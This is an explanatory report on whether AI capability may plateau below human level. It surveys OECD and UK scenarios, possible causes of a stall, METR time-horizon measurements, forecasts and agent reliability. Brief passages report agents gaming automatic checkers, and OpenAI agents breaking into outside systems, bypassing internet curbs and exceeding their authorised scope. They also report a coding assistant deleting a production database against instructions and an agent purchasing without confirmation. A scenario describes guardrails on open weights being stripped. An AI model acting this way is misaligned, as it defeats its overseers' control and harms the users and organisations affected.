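# Deployment and safety if AI capability stays below human level for years

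## What a plateau below human level means

A capability plateau is a period of years in which the best general AI systems become only slightly more capable. They may become cheaper, faster and more widely used, but the range of tasks they can do stays nearly the same. General systems handle many kinds of task, such as writing text or code, or operating a web browser, unlike a program that only plays chess. The plateau is below human level if it begins before any of these systems can do the full range of skilled human cognitive work, unsupervised, as dependably as a competent professional.

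As of late 2026, such a plateau is a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. Constantin reports in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) that researchers on Stanford's 100-year study of AI think scaling, or training ever larger models on ever more data, is running into limits. Within weeks, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A plateau would matter for safety because people could spend years relying more and more on systems with known faults, and it isn't obvious whether that would be safer than rapid progress.

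### The vocabulary

For capability to plateau, frontier models would have to stop improving. These are the most capable general models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra 6.2, which was new in November 2026. Developers are the companies that train frontier models.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human input. Manus, a popular agent, searches the web, writes software and makes purchases online. The software around the model that makes this possible is called scaffolding. It includes memory, web browsers and a computer interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A simple script, for example, can run the code a model has written, feed back any error message and prompt the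 model for another attempt. Better scaffolding can raise what a model achieves without retraining, so a true plateau requires an end to the gains from scaffolding as well as a halt in training better models.

Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the trained parameters of their models, the numbers that encode what a model has learned from data. Anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back.

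A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bengio and colleagues put the time horizon of the best systems of 2025 on software tasks at just over two hours at 50% success, but only about 25 minutes at 80%. By February 2026 the 50% figure had reached 12 hours, according to data from the evaluation organisation METR cited in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

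### Slower growth, winters, pauses and slow adoption

Slower growth is easy to mistake for a plateau, but over five years the two lead to very different levels of capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), quantifies both. In its slower case, each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer than it used to, and by mid-2030 the best systems complete two-day software tasks half the time. In its stalled case, they complete only four-hour tasks at that rate. For the first year or so, an observer would probably struggle to tell the two cases apart.

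An "AI winter" is a slump in funding and enthusiasm for AI. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, describes the usual pattern, in which investors pay for an exciting technology, the profits fail to appear, and the funding shrinks. A winter can cause a plateau, since frontier training runs are expensive, but either can happen without the other. Researchers might keep finding cheaper methods after the money has gone, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a stall with purely technical causes in which investment stays high.

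In a deliberate pause, developers or governments hold back although they know how to make further progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested coordinating a slowdown around perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Kahn, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, 2026). If such an agreement held for years, it would fit the definition of a plateau, and Hobbs and colleagues count policy among the possible causes of a stall. Unlike a stall caused by a missing breakthrough, a pause can end whenever its parties decide to end it.

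Slow adoption, where users lag behind models that have already improved, is nearly the reverse of a plateau, where models stop improving and users catch up. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years of approvals, integration and physician training before wide use. Someone who looked only at productivity statistics could easily confuse slow adoption with a plateau.

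### What "below human level" leaves out

"Below human level" is an odd description of AI systems that prove famous theorems, but their abilities are uneven, or "jagged". Bengio and colleagues report scores above 90% on undergraduate examinations in subjects from chemistry to law and gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also report that leading systems miscount the objects in a picture, and that a single pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task. This unevenness has persisted through a year of rapid gains. In the same newsletter that covers the Riemann proof, thezvi calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

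A single score is a poor measure of whether AI has reached human level. The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human performance. It rated the state of the art in late 2024 at 2 or 3 on all nine. A system could reach 5 on several abilities and still be useless for a job that also depends on the others.

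On most accounts, AI systems still can't work dependably without supervision across the whole range of tasks. An employer can give a professional a vague problem and expect something usable within days, even if the professional discovers partway through that the real problem is a different one. Benchmarks mostly test clear tasks that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than their benchmark horizons suggest. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. Naam is arguing for a position, and frontier research is among the messiest kinds of work. The internal horizon also still grew, so this evidence bears on dependability and doesn't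 show that a plateau has begun.

### The OECD's four futures

Hobbs and colleagues built four classes of scenario for 2030 from expert interviews, the research literature and extrapolated trends. Bengio and colleagues reprint them in the *International AI Safety Report*. Both groups treat all four as plausible and assign no probabilities.

| Scenario class | What the best AI systems can do in 2030 | What they need people for | Historical analogue |
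|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results | Detailed prompting, background information, review | Passenger aircraft speed |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on a computer and the web | Clearly scoped tasks, guidance, review of important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | High-level direction | Moore's law |
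| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals | Collaboration where necessary | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

In the stalled case, the systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, but in more polished products. They have an enormous store of knowledge but still produce confident falsehoods. They solve some university mathematics and other well-structured problems, but do badly on anything novel or fast-changing. Their memory relies on something like notes and snapshots, and on a large amount of text they can process at once. They learn almost no new skills after training. Their work loses coherence over long tasks, so people have to write careful instructions, supply the context and check the result. Robots manage simple jobs in tightly controlled places.

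Bengio and colleagues list several ways AI could plateau below human level: diminishing returns from larger training runs and from "reasoning" systems (models that generate intermediate steps before they answer), trouble obtaining computing power or other inputs, a steep drop in investment, or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. Hobbs and colleagues add public caution and government policy, whether or not the policy is meant to cause a plateau. None of these stops existing systems from spreading, and in the OECD's version companies keep adopting them and building applications on them throughout. The aircraft analogy fits for this reason. Passenger planes levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960, because drag near the speed of sound made anything faster impractical, but flying kept spreading for decades.

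Hobbs and colleagues based their estimates on the 50% time horizons of 2025, assuming each would double once and then stop growing. That gives horizons of a day for PhD-level science questions, four hours for software engineering, and three minutes for using an ordinary computer to reach a specific goal. They also describe a variant in which problem solving keeps improving in narrow fields such as coding and theorem proving but doesn't carry over to anything else.

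The OECD's software figure for mid-2030 is four hours, which is already out of date. METR's measurement stood at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. The Government Office for Science cautions that this measurement covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. Still, if a plateau began in 2027, AI would already be much better at programming than the OECD described. The paper's list of what people have to supply is probably still more accurate than its numbers.

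### One stall, two endings

The OECD paper describes what AI systems can do if progress stalls, but not what life would be like. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had tried to describe that seven months earlier in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which tells five stories about AI up to 2029. Each story has two endings, and the first is called "The Plateau".

The stall in the scenario has two technical causes. First, developers use up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial substitutes are costly and ineffective. Second, they turn to training agents by trial and error against automatic checkers, programs that confirm, for example, that an online order went through correctly. This works well on narrow tasks, but each field needs its own checker, and the agents often learn to trick the checker without mastering the task. A trade war and doubtful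 investors then cut off the money for larger data centres. By late 2026, capability has flattened. Developers shrink existing models until they run on phones and laptops, and some publish older ones for anyone to adapt. Early in 2027, the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as that of any earlier public model.

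In "A Bright Winter", the run yields only modest gains. AI shares crash, start-ups fold, and the largest companies survive on their existing customers. Daily life goes fairly well. Slower change gives people time to adapt, and doctors learn to cross-check diagnostic systems' recommendations. Cybercrime rises, but large enterprises and essential services have strong defences, and no AI-designed bioweapon appears. By 2029 most people regard AI as one more tool.

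In "Decentralised Mayhem" the run succeeds, and the new agent works reliably over much longer tasks. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn the method. Four months later OmniAI, an American open-weight developer, has a comparable model that can find obscure software flaws. It publishes the weights anyway, but withholds the scaffolding that turns the model into a dependable agent and adds guardrails meant to resist malicious retraining. Volunteers soon write their own scaffolding. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the guardrails without weakening the model, and uncensored copies circulate. Ransomware attacks then cripple retailers, logistics networks and town governments, few of which had heeded OmniAI's warnings to upgrade their security. The United States, the European Union and China hurriedly ban open publication of the largest models, but they cannot recall the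 copies already in circulation.

The two endings are an imperfect comparison because capability stays flat in the benign one and jumps in the bad one, so some of the harm comes simply from the system being stronger. But the jump doesn't explain all of the harm. Özcan and colleagues describe no disaster during the months when only closed versions exist. The damage starts once anyone can run a copy without safeguards, and it affects the organisations that had prepared least.

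Two scenarios from the Government Office for Science, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", share the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but differ in security. Neither is a strict plateau, because even that score means systems substantially better than those of 2026, with progress slowing after 2028. In Slow Burn, which scores 4 for security, people grant AI limited access and autonomy, and defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, which scores 2, open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, businesses often give agents considerable autonomy, and attackers outpace defenders. Cuts in investment hold back safety research in both scenarios.

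Scenarios are not evidence of what will happen, because the people who wrote them chose which outcomes to combine, and the British ones deliberately exclude any intervention by the UK government. They do show that informed people can hold capability roughly fixed and still find both a good and a bad future believable. If those people are right, something other than capability determines which future occurs. This could include how often the systems fail in use, whether anyone is still checking for failures, what developers earn by fixing the faults, who can obtain the weights, whether governments stay attentive once the breakthroughs stop (Leicht expected complacency), and how the plateau ends.

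## What could stop progress, and what the evidence of 2026 shows

The effects of a plateau would depend partly on its cause. A shortage of chips would hold back both the development and the use of AI. If training data ran short instead, developers would have plenty of chips but little use for them beyond serving more customers. Neither shortage had stopped progress by late 2026. Most of the evidence from that autumn suggests that progress was speeding up on tasks a computer can grade. The case for a plateau is strongest for work that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

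### Five possible causes

Training data could run out. Developers start by training a model to predict text, which takes a great deal of good text. Once they have used most of what exists, a larger model has little new to learn from. The stall in the "Plateau" story by Özcan and colleagues begins this way. Constantin reports that the Stanford AI100 researchers think scaling is running into limits, which is a broader version of the same worry. If data were the limit, every developer would face it, so the leaders would lose their advantage and open-weight developers would catch up. Developers could still make the same capabilities cheaper.

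Returns to computation could also fall. Part of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training against automatic checkers. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on METR's figures from January 2026, argues that this source of progress will fade. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of a developer's computing power, the developer can expand it many times over without buying more chips. If the share is 2%, it can grow 25-fold before it reaches half of the total. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total does. The commentary forecasts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

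That would be slower growth, which isn't yet a plateau, and METR's numbers showed no sign of it by November 2026. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the argument some support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. If a speed-up comes from one new method, it may last only until that method stops producing large gains.

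A shortage of chips, electricity or money would stop larger training runs directly. Money looked plentiful in the spring of 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Higher revenue pays for more computing power. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, the current pace depends on budget growth that can't continue for many more years. Investors could also cut their funding sooner. thezvi reports that the market fell so far in late 2026 that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.

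Training methods might work only where a computer can check the answer. Tests can check a program, and software can verify every step of a formal proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and thezvi reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in this way, because the results may take years to appear and experts may still disagree about them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If it carries over poorly, the plateau will be partial, and AI will keep improving at mathematics and coding but not at judgement.

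Developers or governments could also limit AI capability on purpose. OpenAI did this several times in 2026, after its agents broke into outside systems. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it said it would pause training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

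None of these ceilings amounted to a plateau. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Huang and Trump disagreed with it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its capabilities kept rising while Amodei asked for restraint. In a second essay, described in Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since set out what AI legislation should include, but his proposals aren't binding.

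If a ceiling applied only to releases, outsiders would see a plateau while developers' private models kept improving. A ceiling that depends on a developer's own risk thresholds works only if someone notices when a model crosses one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

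Which kinds of progress continued would depend on what caused the plateau. The table shows what seems likely if each cause acted alone. All of it is inference, since no such plateau has happened.

| Cause | What stops | Price and efficiency | Open-weight models | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | Gains from training larger models on more text | Keep improving | Catch up, because the leaders face the same limit | Continues |
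| Falling returns to computation | Gains from larger training runs of any kind | Keep improving, perhaps faster, as developers turn to cutting costs | Catch up | Continues |
| Too few chips, too little power or money | Larger training runs | Efficiency improves, but scarcity may keep prices up | Old models keep circulating; new ones depend on who can still pay to train them | Slows if chips or power are short |
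| Training that needs automatic checks | Progress on judgement and open-ended work | Keep improving | Catch up on judgement, may still trail in coding | Fastest where results are easy to check |
| A deliberate ceiling | Training or release above the limit | Keep improving below the limit | Catch up to the limit, and pass it if the rules don't bind their developers | Continues with the permitted models |

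A shortage of chips or power differs from the other things that could stop progress because users and developers compete for the same machines. Developers already use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

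### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence against an early plateau comes from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and a week later published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for such work, though developers do give it access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

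The researchers relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one general score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times.

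The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam's explanation is that Anthropic started behind its rivals and sped up partly by catching up with them, in which case its acceleration need not mean that the frontier as a whole sped up.

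Unreleased models also account for some of the difference between METR's estimate and earlier ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher number because it included newer models that the public could not use. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that public models alone could still show a single jump in capability followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. An outside observer might therefore notice a plateau, or the end of one, months after the developers did.

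METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI itself, mostly from models working as research assistants rather than as autonomous researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

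If the 80% figure is roughly right, it weakens the argument from scaling limits. Researchers with better assistants might find a way around a shortage of data or a missing algorithm sooner, though a shortage of electricity would be harder to get around. The AI100 researchers could be right about the limits of larger training runs but wrong about progress, if developers gain enough from better methods.

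METR's most relevant finding about a plateau is that it saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned more, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion. The finding also covers only 12 months, so a plateau that began in 2028 would be consistent with everything METR found.

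Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi notes that the redactions include the analysis of the bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

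Even full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV reports some disagreement within the team. METR also says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. The study is good evidence that Anthropic had not reached a plateau by October 2026, but much weaker evidence about how long its pace can last.

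### Time horizons keep growing

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, covers many developers. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

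From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or a 3.3-fold increase each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The update includes more open-ended and much longer tasks than the original set. On its face, this rate of growth is far from a plateau.

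The new tasks address a real weakness. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and by early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites this interval and concludes that the acceleration in those months might be real or a statistical artefact.

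In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks the set contains. The set has changed since 2025, so this could affect comparisons between the seven-month and 3.6-month figures. These problems make the exact rate uncertain, but they give little reason to think that the horizon has stopped growing.

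Witkin objects more fundamentally, in *Against the METR graph*, that we can learn almost nothing about real work from the graph. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents to coordinate with, few involve scarce resources, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also considers the people whose completion times METR used as its human baseline too few and too unrepresentative. METR concedes much of the point about tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

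Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. Horizons that grow tenfold a year show that developers can still improve their models at something difficult, but they can't show that the same improvement extends to work without a clear goal or test of success, which is where a partial plateau would be.

### Weaker evidence on judgement

The November update contains a small test of such work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff rated the designs borderline useful at best, though Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments, but less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that the results didn't surprise him and that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

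A low score on one date doesn't show whether progress has stopped, since models did badly at most mathematics before they became good at it. To find a partial plateau, METR would have to give the same judgement tasks to successive generations of models and see those scores stay flat while the coding scores rose. METR has made a start with two kinds of task, one of them judged by its own staff.

OpenAI has a longer record of this kind, which estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks without human help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. They still failed more often than they succeeded, but one wouldn't expect gains like these during a plateau.

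Success also varied with the type of work. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

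This pattern doesn't fit well with the theory that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer. Communication scores much higher than code, even though code is easier to check. The communication tasks may have been simpler, or researchers may be more willing to accept an adequate message than adequate software. Either way, a task that is easy to check in a benchmark can still be hard in a real company, where new code has to work with a lot of existing code.

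The OpenAI figures are the company's own estimates, and they depend on which tasks researchers choose to give their agents. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate progress. On the other hand, TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct, and that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

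Naam bases the case against benchmark horizons on these figures and similar ones from Google. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, AI systems can handle real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI number includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times higher.

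The two measures define an hour of work differently, which explains part of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, like a freelance contractor on the first day. Someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours could count as one hour inside OpenAI. That still leaves a gap of three or four times, and the most obvious possible cause is messier work.

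Even the full 33-fold gap would imply a delay rather than a plateau. It is about five doublings, so if real horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would reach the benchmark figure about 18 months late. Naam's argument therefore depends on real horizons growing more slowly, as OpenAI's did between June and October. That evidence covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI changed its methodology between its September and November reports. If the slower growth continues through 2027, it will support Naam's argument far more strongly than the size of the gap does now.

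### Could the curve already be bending?

Another challenge to METR replaces its exponential trend with an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. An S-curve fits the idea of a plateau, and nothing in the real world grows exponentially forever. But it is hard to estimate where the curve will level off using only data from its early part.

The usual S-curve is the logistic, in which capability at time *t* is *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))). Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the rate of growth, and *m* is the midpoint, when capability reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later therefore leaves the early part of the curve practically unchanged. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a curve with a ceiling a thousand times higher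 and a midpoint only three years later would be hard to tell from the original using early data.

METR rejects the logistic curve because, it says, it has seen no sign of the exponential growth slowing down, and small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have found the ceiling in METR's data. But it also means the data can't rule out a fairly close ceiling, since an exponential curve fits the early part of a logistic curve just as well.

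### What forecasters expect

The most prominent forecasts of November 2026 don't include a plateau. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI improves AI, in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government.

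Mother Jones says these people belong to a small circle whose premises remain hotly contested, and reports that even most of that circle thinks such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, a little later than Kokotajlo's date. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning had used up its room to grow, but still gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. A forecaster can therefore expect a slowdown without expecting a plateau below human level.

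Recent forecasts of benchmark progress have mostly been too low. In early 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that a month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it went to Anthropic.

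By contrast, forecasts of how well AI does real work have been too high. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. Its authors had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ considerably, and they have since revised their forecasts. The sceptics' recent forecasts have therefore been poor for tests but better for real work. A plateau in 2027 would surprise most of the forecasters discussed here. They have much less evidence about later years, because even METR, which had more access than any other outsider, looked only 12 months ahead.

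## Why errors persist, and what they cost at scale

If capability stopped rising, the systems in use would keep roughly the same failure rates. A system that sometimes completes a task correctly may still be unfit to do it alone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) judge an agent's fitness by how its output is used. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but it is unacceptable where its output is the final action. For example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation.

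### A constant rate of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simple model of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a skilled person would need. Each agent therefore has a half-life, as radioactive atoms do, which is its 50% time horizon. If *T*50 is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*50).

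One possible reason errors persist is that a long task has many steps, and failure at any one of them ruins the whole task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

This formula lets us calculate all the other horizons from one measured horizon. The horizon at success rate *p* is *T*50 × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 of *T*50 at 80% success and 0.0145 of it at 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore manage tasks of about 5.2 hours at 80% success, 14 minutes at 99%, and less than a minute and a half at 99.9%.

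While models improve quickly, users who need high reliability can wait for a better one. Ord calculated that if time horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the wait would be under two years. In a plateau, waiting doesn't help. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours will still have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes unless somebody improves the way it is used.

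### Testing the formula

If a model failed at a constant rate throughout a task, its 80% success horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates show a larger gap. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would give 93 minutes at 80%, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which would give at least 5.2 hours at 80%, but its estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes. Earlier models showed a similar gap. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

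Some of the gap may come from the way METR fits its curves. METR (2026) explains in a research note that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and often raises the 50% horizon. In one experiment, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Across recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.5, Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of about 60 minutes, and the measured one would be 54. The gap on its own is therefore weak evidence against Ord's model.

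The meaning of an 80% horizon is open to dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) points out that tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, Moss's method gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because very hard tasks pull the average down. The random-task figure is the relevant one for an employer who hands over whatever work comes in. METR's own figure on its newer suite is 42 minutes. A METR statistician who tried a similar method got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so Moss's 5-minute estimate may be too pessimistic.

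When METR ran GPT-5 several times on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. If METR's fitted success rates were right and every run were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Failures cluster by task, so a 50% horizon partly reflects how many tasks an agent can do, and only partly chance on each task.

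Repeated runs also allow a sharper test of whether the failure rate is constant. If it were, four successes in a row on one task would be as likely as one success on a task four times as long. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary one, even if some tasks are riskier than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Requiring repeated success shortens the horizon less than Ord's model implies because an agent that has succeeded once at a task is likely to succeed at it again.

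### Does the risk fall as the task goes on?

A supervisor could watch the start of a task and then leave if an agent's risk of failure fell as it worked, but would need to watch the end most closely if the risk rose. Hamilton (2026) tried to find out how the risk changes by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* to Ord's formula, so that the probability of success is 0.5^((*t*/*T*50)^*k*). When *k* is 1 the risk is constant, and when *k* is below 1 it falls over time. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but size made no clear difference to *k*.

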